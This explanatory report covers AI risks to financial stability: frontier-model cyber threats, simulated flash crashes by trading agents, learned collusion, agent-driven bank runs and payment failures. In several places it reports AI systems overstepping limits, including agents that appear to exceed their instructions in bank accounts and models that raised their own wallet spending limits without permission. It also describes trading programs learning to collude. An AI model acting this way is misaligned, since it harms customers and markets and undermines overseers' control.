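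The ESRB's accompanying report describes three hypothetical scenarios. In one, criminals repeatedly attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms, and customers gradually move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign states spy on large banks and central banks for years while everything appears to work normally. The most severe is a coordinated attack on payment and settlement systems, accompanied by a disinformation campaign meant to cause public panic. The ESRB assigns no probability to any of them, and the most severe scenario assumes that backup arrangements fail. Authorities can therefore use it to prepare for a crisis, but not to estimate how likely one is.

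The Bank of England's scenarios, also published in July, depend on how much models improve, how soon attackers get them and how fast firms adapt. In the best case, defenders keep up but are under constant strain and newly dependent on AI companies. In the worst case, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows sharply and a system-wide event becomes more likely. The middle scenario seems the most realistic. In it, large banks strengthen their defences, but smaller shared suppliers, telecoms networks and energy companies do not, so disruption reaches many banks from outside. The CrowdStrike outage also reached banks from outside, although it was caused by an error rather than an attack.

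Bailey's letter to the G20, published on 31 August, received the most attention. The FSB's press release (2026) called the effect of "frontier AI" (the most advanced models) on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". The phrase comes right after a sentence about these models' abilities, so it most naturally means that cyber risk is the most immediate danger they pose. Seers, of Reuters, reported it as the most immediate concern for the global financial system, which is a larger claim. Bailey's letter also covered government debt, private lending and high share prices.

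The press release and the FSB's summary of Bailey's letter do not name AI agents, but both refer to frontier models with "increasingly sophisticated autonomy". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* that the letter did cite the attack on Hugging Face. Bailey was therefore writing about advanced AI in general, including people who use it to attack, and agents acting on their own were at most an example.

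Three months later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was more explicit. It cites the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and says recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The Bank also plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

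### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and so far defenders have had better access to them. Bailey told Parliament in July that organisations seemed to have used the most capable models mainly to find and fix flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. A fix in widely used software protects every firm that installs it, so firms' reliance on the same software can help defenders too. AI also helped Hugging Face detect OpenAI's agents and analyse the attack within hours.

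The evidence that attackers have an advantage is that flaws are easier to find than to fix. According to the Bank of England, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms, but somebody has to check them, and volunteers maintain many of these programs.

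Fixing most of a program's flaws may give defenders little protection. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one, and one is enough to break in. If the maker fixes 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 100. If the maker fixes 99%, the chance falls to 40%, and at 99.8% it is 10%, so most of the benefit comes from fixing the last 10% of flaws. The example leaves out banks' several layers of defence, which lower the risk, and the new flaws that each software version can add, which raise it. But it shows why the ESRB can reasonably expect attackers to gain in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long run.

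Defenders' better access may not last. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can often easily remove the models' safeguards. By that estimate, anyone could download a model as capable as those of spring 2026 at some point between the summer of 2026 and early 2027. Access is also unequal among defenders. European banks received the new models later than American ones, and in June US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its latest models until 1 July. Security staff and tools also cost small banks more relative to their size.

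Pinsent Masons reported that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, urged businesses in an open letter of 27 August to defend themselves with frontier AI, warning that "status quo security won't be enough". Some signatories sell the tools they recommended, but the results at Mozilla suggest the advice is sound for firms with enough engineers to act on what the tools find.

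The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on the software. Defenders have better prospects in popular, modern products with well-staffed makers, such as Firefox. Attackers have the advantage in old banking systems, small suppliers' products and neglected open-source libraries, where finding flaws now takes little effort but fixing them still takes a lot. Even large suppliers may patch too slowly. On 3 December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Banks can speed up their own testing, but they still depend on suppliers to write the patches.

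## Can trading agents cause or deepen a market crash?

AI agents can disturb a market by selling at the same time, without breaking into any system. In simulations, a few hundred agents have caused some crashes and deepened others, but there is no known case of investigators tracing a real market fall to AI agents. In the most detailed test, Wang and Saxena recorded how three language models trade, then had simulated agents trade the same way.

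### What makes a model sell

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each judged 108 market snapshots three times. In every snapshot, the model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined one of nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with a position that was either new or already down 3%. Half of them also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities.

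DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but it also sold up to a third of the time when its position was losing money.

Selling on such a report can be reasonable, since a real investigation would usually lower the share price, but the models rarely sold only a small amount or waited for confirmation. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in at least 20 of 27 cases when the news was a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation, even when the prompt imitated a trading desk with a cautious risk manager.

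Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release modelled on the one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases when shown the false 2013 tweet about the White House and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 cases, usually replying that the report needed confirmation, so some current models can be careful with some kinds of news.

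Gemini's result on the tweet depended on the researchers' change of "Barack Obama" to "the President". With the original wording, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about the event in training, which would not help it with a new hoax.

### How 200 agents crash a simulated market

The simulation covered one hour of trading in one asset, worth $100 throughout. Each agent managed 300 shares for one retail investor and made a trading decision every 240 seconds, because TradingAgents, the most widely used published design, takes at least that long to make one. The agents started at different times, so their decisions were spread across each 240-second interval. Other simulated traders bought below $100 and sold above it. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

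Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these.

The speed of the selling explains most of this. For every dollar that the price fell below $100, the simulated buyers bought 80 shares a second. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until

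gap in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the gap should be $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares, but they sell nearly all of them within four minutes of the headline. That is about 470 shares a second, which gives an average gap of about $5.80. The price fell further than that at its lowest point, by about 9.6%, because the agents' orders arrived in blocks that sometimes bunched together and because the simulated market became thinner as prices grew more volatile.

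The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold. Their owners lost 5.2% of their holdings with 400 agents and 10.5% with 800. An attacker who had bet on a fall before planting the story could have profited without compromising any of the agents.

### Selling into a fall

Agents can also turn a small price fall into a crash without planted news. DeepSeek agents sold during a 2.6% fall, turning it into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% of runs with 300. It took 800 Gemini agents to cause a crash in 92% of runs, partly because some bought as the price fell. Luna agents had no effect.

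Wang and Saxena also simulated a larger sale that, without any agents, lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as the market fell in May 2010. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. It fell 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, and with Luna agents it fell 9.2%, the same as with no agents. The often-quoted 17.3% therefore reflects DeepSeek's behavior more than that of AI agents in general.

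These results also rest on only nine answers per model in each market state. When the researchers resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%. For 800 Gemini agents facing the smaller sale, the outcome ranged from no crashes to a crash in every run. The result for the headline is firmer, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it.

### Faster, slower and more varied agents

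Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time to see what the crashes depend on. The table shows some of their results. All the agents used DeepSeek except where the models are mixed.

| Setting | Headline causes a crash, 200 agents | Headline causes a crash, 400 agents | Fall in the 2010-sized crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: one decision every 240 seconds | 92% | 100% | 17.3% |
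| One decision every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Faster agents did more damage because they sold while prices were falling, before buyers had absorbed the earlier sales. Varying the length of the agents' cycles helped most after the headline, since it spread the orders over a longer period. It raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders had a similar effect, preventing every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

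Mixing the models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Mixing them did soften the 2010-sized crash, because a third of the agents then behaved like Luna and ignored falling prices. Agents given the personality of a long-term saver or value investor did not sell after the headline, but those told to follow momentum sold as prices fell, so even Luna agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to 12.7%.

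The number of agents needed to crash a market grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth. In every run, 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, but each would need to hold $30,000 of the same stock and trade the way the same model does.

### Which controls stopped the crashes

The researchers tested three controls that published trading agents lack. A halt outside the model blocked an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A second-source rule let agents act on news only if another source confirmed it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

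| Control | False headline | Small sell-off | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt worked in all three cases because a price drop triggers it regardless of the cause and without any decision by the model. In this quiet simulated market, a drop of roughly a quarter of 1% within a minute was enough to trigger it, which led to false alarms. Without any shock, it stopped DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Real stock prices often move by a quarter of 1%, so a broker would need a higher threshold. The halt and hard limits still worked well with a threshold two thirds higher.

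To test whether a halt traps investors when the bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the asset's real value by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held the asset. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

Requiring a second source removed the effect of the false headline but did not help when agents were reacting to prices. This check also fails if one outlet copies another. When it covered only half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only the name of the source would probably have let through all four historical hoaxes, which came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release wire.

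A loss limit works only if it stops the agent from trading, whereas a stop-loss sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When the researchers gave every agent a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more. If all 400 agents sell in the same second, the price in this market drops by $48 even under calm conditions. The halt couldn't prevent these sales because stop-loss orders bypassed it. Real investors set their stop-losses at different levels, so such a collapse is unlikely, but a default setting in a popular app could put many of them at similar levels.

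### Why the exchange pause didn't start

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which can pause trading in a single stock. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In Wang and Saxena's market, the false headline never triggered this pause, even with 400 agents.

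Sudden falls trigger the pause, but the agents sold too gradually to set it off. Suppose a stock's price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the stock has lost 8% without reaching the limit. If it had lost 8% in a few seconds, the average would still have been near $100 and the price would have hit the limit at about $95.

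With the pause rule in place, 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down 8.2% after the headline. The rule was more useful in the 2010-sized crash, where trading paused twice per run and the fall shrank from 17.3% to 12.9%. Exchanges could compare prices over a longer period to catch slower falls, but this would interrupt ordinary trading more often.

### What the simulated market leaves out

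The market had only one asset, so a crash could not spread to other stocks or to futures, the way the 2010 crash did. The market was also thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, whereas a sale of that size would barely move Microsoft's share price. The results are therefore more relevant to small companies' shares than to the whole stock market.

The agents were simpler than real ones. They did no research, had no memory and sold everything in one order. One check suggests that using recorded decisions did not distort the main result. Luna made 10,003 new decisions based on prices that the agents' own sales had moved. The market crashed in 14 of 15 runs, as often as with the recorded decisions.

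The simulation includes no human responses, such as the company denying the story or an owner overruling an agent, either of which would make a real crash milder. But a real crash could also be worse, because the simulated buyers never run out of money or become too afraid to buy, as many real buyers did in 2010.

The experiment also leaves out options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that any US customer could let an agent trade options. Dealers who have sold options sometimes protect themselves by selling the shares as the price falls, so many similar option orders from agents could push down the share price too. Wang and Saxena raise this possibility but do not test it.

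### Do published trading agents have these controls?

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading designs to find out which controls are common. They scored each design on four crash measures (foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, limiting losses and recovering) and on resistance to attack. Twelve of the 15 got no credit on at least one crash measure, and no design got full credit on any. No paper described a halt that works without calling the model, and none combined a record of where news came from with a check against a second source.

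The released code sometimes had weaker risk controls than the paper described. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the model writes a stop-loss figure into its report, but nothing enforces it. The designs also share much of their exposure, since 14 of the 15 read news and 12 were tested on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

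These are research prototypes, and none of the seven code releases can place an order. A company that connects one to a brokerage account may add its own controls. US brokers must also block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, but a customer's sale of 300 shares they own would normally go through. The detailed ratings deserve some caution because a language model that rated the same papers disagreed with the researchers on 53% of the individual judgments. The finding that none of the code enforces a loss limit is easier to verify and more important.

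### How many harmful agents does it take?

Every agent in Wang and Saxena's market worked as designed. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined a market in which some agents set out to do harm. The simulated agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded with each other for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents talked up an asset to sell it at an inflated price. A run counted as a collapse only if the harmful messages spread widely and the price or the ease of trading was badly disrupted.

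In a group of 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when about five agents (4.7%) were harmful. In a group of 2,000, it reached 50% when 44 agents (2.2%) were harmful. According to the fitted curve, each doubling of the group lowers the share of harmful agents needed for a 50% chance of collapse by about 14%, but raises the number needed by about 71%.

An attacker therefore has to control more agents to disrupt a larger group. The same few harmful agents also did less damage as the group grew, whether or not the market became deeper too. But a company that screens its agents and always misses 3% would face more risk as its group grew, because that 3% would be below the threshold in a group of 100 and above it in a group of 2,000.

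Doubling the agents' average number of connections lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, while making them more conformist hardly changed it. This fits the formula for the reproduction number, which rises with the number of readers per message.

Only a small number of the agents ran on language models, and the rest followed fixed rules. A version with no language models showed the same pattern with up to 1,000 agents, so the findings are more about networks and markets in general than about AI. They also depend on the type of manipulation. When harmful agents faked trading volume instead, the market never collapsed, even when 12% of the agents took part.

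### When the risk rules matter more than the model

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated agents that manage savings for many clients across 20 US stocks. If the agents' models were as concentrated as consumer chatbots are now, with one company holding about 80% of the market, their opinions would be only as diverse as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. In the simulation, this concentration did not deepen market-wide falls. The agents mostly acted on their shared opinions by moving money from one stock to another, so they crowded into the same stocks but did not all leave the market.

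Automatic risk rules caused selling across the whole market. Some agents cut their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and some halved them after a loss of 15%. Kohli compared these agents with older automated advisers that made the same investment judgments but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents lowered the market 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as the older advisers did. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market made the fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

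Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading together reduced these worst-case falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Using more AI suppliers had no effect, probably because a rule outside the model triggers sales in Kohli's simulation, and changing the model leaves that rule in place. Mixing models by adding Luna did soften the 2010-sized crash in Wang and Saxena's market, where the model itself decides whether to sell.

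Kohli's agents follow equations, not a language model. 10% of the market is also far more than agents manage today, and the size of the extra fall in 2020 depends on how strongly each sale is assumed to move prices. The finding about timing is more reliable, because Wang and Saxena found something similar with a very different market.

### Other simulated markets

Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether language-model traders create bubbles. In TwinMarket, which had up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread and pushed prices up, which seemed to justify the optimism, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. But in laboratory-style markets, most language models kept prices close to the true value, and Ross and colleagues found that such traders improved prices when they had accurate information. One possible reason for the difference is that TwinMarket's agents could influence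 one another through a simulated social network. Agents in the other two experiments also had good information about the asset's value, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices and a headline.

Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of learning agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Agents that followed the crowd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while those trained to manipulate prices produced the fewest but longest. This was a pilot with three currencies, so it is only tentative evidence that crowd-following and manipulation call for different safeguards.

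### Can trading agents learn to collude?

Traders with private information can profit from it only until the price reflects it. When they compete, they trade heavily and the price adjusts quickly, but if they all hold back, each can earn more for longer at the expense of everyone else in the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

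Dou and colleagues identified two ways that trading programs can collude. In one, each program limits its trading as long as the price suggests that the others are doing the same. If the price moves too much, each program starts trading heavily, which punishes any program that stopped limiting its trades. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't tell whether a rival or random trading moved the price.

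Trading programs can also keep profits high without any strategy, in which case a regulator looking for threats or secret messages would find none. A program trades heavily, loses money through bad luck and never does so again. If every program makes the same mistake, they all trade too cautiously and profits stay high. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this can persist even in efficient markets.

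Trading too little makes prices less informative and shares harder to trade, but it doesn't by itself cause a crash. Programs that plan ahead are more worrying. In simulations in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), they learned to buy together until other investors followed the rising price, then to sell together at the top. This strategy requires many investors who chase price trends. The coordination is also hard to sustain, because once a bubble has grown, each program gains by selling before the others. Goldstein (2026) concludes from this line of research that autonomous trading algorithms can make prices more volatile and fragile.

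It is less clear how often programs would learn this outside a carefully designed simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two simulated companies that set prices with learning algorithms. In 36% of runs, the algorithms learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. An agent that makes one decision every 240 seconds would need about two years of trading to complete that many rounds, although a developer could train it in a simulator first.

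Some critics reject the word "collusion". *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) argues that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This objection to the label is fair, and it matters to prosecutors, who may have nobody to charge, but other investors lose the same amount whether or not the programs intended it. The bigger gap in the evidence is that Dou and colleagues' programs learned only from their own profits, whereas today's trading agents mostly run on language models that companies trained for general use.

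### No known case in a real market

Warnings about trading agents, including the Bank of England's, are still based on simulations and earlier crashes involving automated trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, calls flash crashes involving such agents "mechanistically plausible", which means they could happen, not that any has. Gong studied real share prices, but measured their response to announcements about what AI agents can do rather than the effects of agents' trading.

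The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because few people could detect one. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* records how agents at different firms act together in a live market. If a few hundred agents sold a small company's shares after a false report, the trading record might look like an ordinary sell-off. The evidence is somewhat more reassuring for large stocks, since agents manage too few accounts to move their prices easily.

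## Could AI agents make bank runs and payment failures faster?

Agents that manage people's cash could drain a bank the way trading agents crash a simulated market, by all reacting to one signal at once. AI agents have not caused a bank run. Large US banks still stop most outside agents from moving customers' money, so the concern rests mainly on the theory of bank runs and on how fast depositors withdrew their money from a bank in 2023 without any agents.

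### Why a sound bank can run out of money

A bank owes its depositors money on demand but lends much of it out for years. A bank with deposits of 100, cash of 20, and loans worth 90 if held until repaid is solvent, because its assets exceed its deposits by 10. But if it had to sell all the loans in a hurry and buyers paid only 85% of that value, it would have 20 + 0.85 × 90 = 96.5, which is less than it owes.

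Whether a depositor should leave therefore depends on what the others do. If fewer than about 77 of the 100 leave, the remaining loans still cover the remaining deposits, and anyone who stays gets paid in full. If more leave, the forced sales destroy so much value that those who stay take a loss. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983. Each depositor does best by doing what they expect the others to do. The theory can't predict whether a run will happen, as Rajan and Ruaño (2026) point out in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*.

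### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It was weaker than the bank in this example because rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital.

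The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about 24% of the bank's deposits and three times its liquid assets, which Rajan and Ruaño put at $13 billion. The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it first. By comparison, Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail, lost about $17 billion in deposits over roughly ten days in 2008.

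Rajan and Ruaño also cite payments data showing that 22 banks had run-like outflows that month, driven by a small number of large depositors. So most of the money withdrawn in the 2023 runs was not household savings. For AI agents to cause a similar run, they would probably have to work in companies' finance departments, whereas most of the agents that banks complain about today work for consumers.

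### Barr's warning

In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) argued on 16 November 2026 that customers once had to make transfers themselves, while an agent could spot "yield differentials or stability signals" and move the money at once. This could cause "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to find cash or for regulators to step in, according to the passages quoted by Charles (2026) in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*. The economist Simon Johnson, also describing a possibility, told a US House subcommittee that it would be "seconds, not minutes", as reported in Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

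Barr reported that major banks have already found agents attempting to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks can't verify who sent the agent, whether the customer agreed or whether the action matches the customer's instructions. Some of these agents may be doing exactly what their owners asked.

Axios reported in October that customers had given their logins to agents, and that some agents appeared to exceed their instructions and some had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Nobody has published figures on how much money these agents move.

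### From ten hours to five minutes

Suppose customers of the example bank become nervous and withdraw 2 an hour. Its cash of 20 lasts ten hours, which may be long enough to borrow from the central bank. Now suppose AI agents control 30 of the deposits, check the news every five minutes, and withdraw all of it if the bank's share price drops by 10%. After such a drop, the bank runs out of cash within five minutes. It is still solvent but can't sell its loans quickly enough to cover the withdrawals.

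The table shows how the outcome changes with the agents' triggers, deposit insurance and a limit on transfers. In every case, other customers keep withdrawing 2 an hour.

| Case | Agents try to withdraw | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 10 hours |
| All agents have the same trigger | 30 | Under 5 minutes |
| Different triggers, weak feedback | 10 | 5 hours |
| Different triggers, strong feedback | 25 | Under 40 minutes |
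| Same trigger, but 80% of the agents' money is insured and stays | 6 | 7 hours |
| Same trigger, but agents can move only 10% of their original balance an hour | 3 an hour | 4 hours |

In the cases with different triggers, the most sensitive agents withdraw after a 5% fall in the share price and the least sensitive after a 35% fall, with the rest spread evenly between. A 10% fall makes agents withdraw 5, and news of the outflow then lowers the share price further. If each 1 withdrawn lowers the price by another 0.5 percentage points, the fall stops at 15%, by which point the agents have withdrawn 10. If each 1 lowers it by 0.8 points, the fall heads toward 30%, and the agents try to withdraw more than the bank has. Agents built on the same few models may have less varied triggers than this, since similar models tend to make similar decisions.

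Deposit insurance helps only if it covers the agents' money. If 94% of deposits were uninsured, as at Silicon Valley Bank, the agents would still try to withdraw about 28. Transfer limits can slow a run, but they can also start one, because an agent that expects a limit has a reason to withdraw before it applies. Human investors behaved similarly in March 2020, when they withdrew fastest from the US money market funds that were closest to being allowed to block withdrawals.

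### Language models as depositors

Rajan and Ruaño simulated three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old model, played each depositor. It read about the bank's condition, the depositor's insurance status, recent withdrawals and other depositors' posts, then chose to withdraw or stay. The first two banks failed, while the regional bank lost only 6% of its deposits. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, compared with 34.5% for insured depositors.

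The second rate is more troubling, because insured depositors would have lost nothing by staying. If real agents behaved the same way, the agents in the insurance example above would withdraw about 13 instead of 6, and the bank's cash would last less than three and a half hours.

However, these rates are weak evidence of how real agents would behave. The simulated Silicon Valley Bank lost 30% of its deposits, less than either group's rate, so the rates probably count decisions to withdraw rather than money paid out. The researchers also scripted part of the bank's decline and wrote thresholds for elevated risk into the model's instructions. And the model simulated human depositors rather than an agent instructed to protect a customer's savings.

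In a separate check that is more informative about agents, the researchers compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment on bank runs. Like people, the model mostly waited when a bank was fairly safe and withdrew early more often when it was fragile, but its choices varied less than theirs. This makes the model a less accurate simulation of people, and it would be dangerous among real agents because more of them would withdraw at the same time.

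### Agents that chase interest

The investment firm Apollo raises a different danger in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, where it expects that AI assistants could soon move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that earn no interest. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

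This would hurt banks, but it isn't a run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense. A saver who moves for a better rate gains whatever other savers do, so fear doesn't make the outflow grow, and a bank can keep the money by paying more. Apollo also sells investments that compete with bank deposits. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, argues that most of the cash would stay within the banking system and that agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten deposits. That is reassuring for the system as a whole, but a single bank can still fail while its rivals have plenty of cash, and lower profits leave every bank with less to absorb losses.

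*华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that Wells Fargo chief executive Charles Scharf called the worry completely exaggerated because customers have long been able to find better rates and move their money online. But the $1.6 trillion has not moved, which suggests that many customers don't do this. Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cite this inertia and technical hurdles as reasons such runs are unlikely. The technical hurdles are the stronger argument, because an agent removes the inertia as soon as its owner switches it on.

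For now, bank restrictions make it hard for AI agents to move customers' money. JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials, Citigroup allows outside services only to read account data, and Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The German bank Scalable Capital lets assistants place trades that the customer approves, but not make payments or withdrawals, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026).

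An AI agent that can view accounts but not move money could still help start a bank run. Meta's Muse, an assistant launched in September 2026, can see users' balances through the data company Plaid. If it told a million customers of one bank on the same morning that the bank looked unstable, many could move their money out themselves within minutes.

Agents could also bring money into a bank. If the example bank raised its interest rate and other agents deposited 12 within the same five minutes, it would lose only a net 18 and survive the first cycle. Insured savers have little reason to care whether a bank is sound, so the weakest banks could attract the most money by offering the highest rates. US law restricts brokered deposits at weakly capitalised banks for this reason. Agents may also be less prone to panic than people. Hansen and Lee's agents mostly trusted their own information over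 the crowd's, which would slow a run unless they all read the same rumour.

### Payments that repeat

Agents that shop and pay bills can cause trouble even if they never move savings. Two industry specialists quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A burst of payments at 3 a.m. may be a sign of theft if a person normally runs the account, but may be normal if an agent does.

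The simplest failure needs no thief. An agent sends a payment, receives no confirmation because the system is slow, and tries again. If a share *f* of attempts goes unconfirmed and agents retry until they succeed, the number of attempts rises to

1 / (1 − *f*)

times the normal level. It doubles when *f* is 50% and rises tenfold when *f* is 90%. The extra traffic slows the system further and raises *f*, so a short delay can become an outage. If the unconfirmed payments had in fact gone through, customers also pay several times over.

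Engineers prevent double payments by giving each payment a unique reference, so the bank ignores repeats. This fails if an agent retries a payment by starting a new form and gets a new reference. Ordinary software has already caused large errors of this kind. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling error at Santander's UK bank duplicated about 75,000 payments worth £130 million. Santander could see that its own system was at fault and ask other banks to help recover the money. If a popular agent duplicated payments for customers of 50 banks, each bank would see only a small part of the problem.

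It is also unclear who would bear the loss. US rules protect consumers from unauthorised transfers, but if consumers give someone their login, the rules generally don't cover that person's transfers until the consumers tell the bank to stop them. Lawyers expect court disputes over how these laws apply to agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. JPMorgan's executives have said that customers could be liable, while Bank of America is keeping its restrictions until it works out who is responsible. During a mass error, banks that feared having to cover the losses might reject all agents' payments, including the correct ones.

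### Transfers that nobody can reverse

Mistakes are harder to undo with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a constant value, usually one dollar. Users can send them at any hour, and no bank can recall a transfer once the network confirms it. Some issuers can freeze stolen tokens, but only if they act before the thief exchanges them for something else.

Charles reports that AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the crypto company Coinbase. The count doesn't show how much money moved, and many small purchases would matter little to the financial system. Charles also reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from Circle, a stablecoin issuer, without human permission. The article doesn't describe the test, so the figure is hard to judge.

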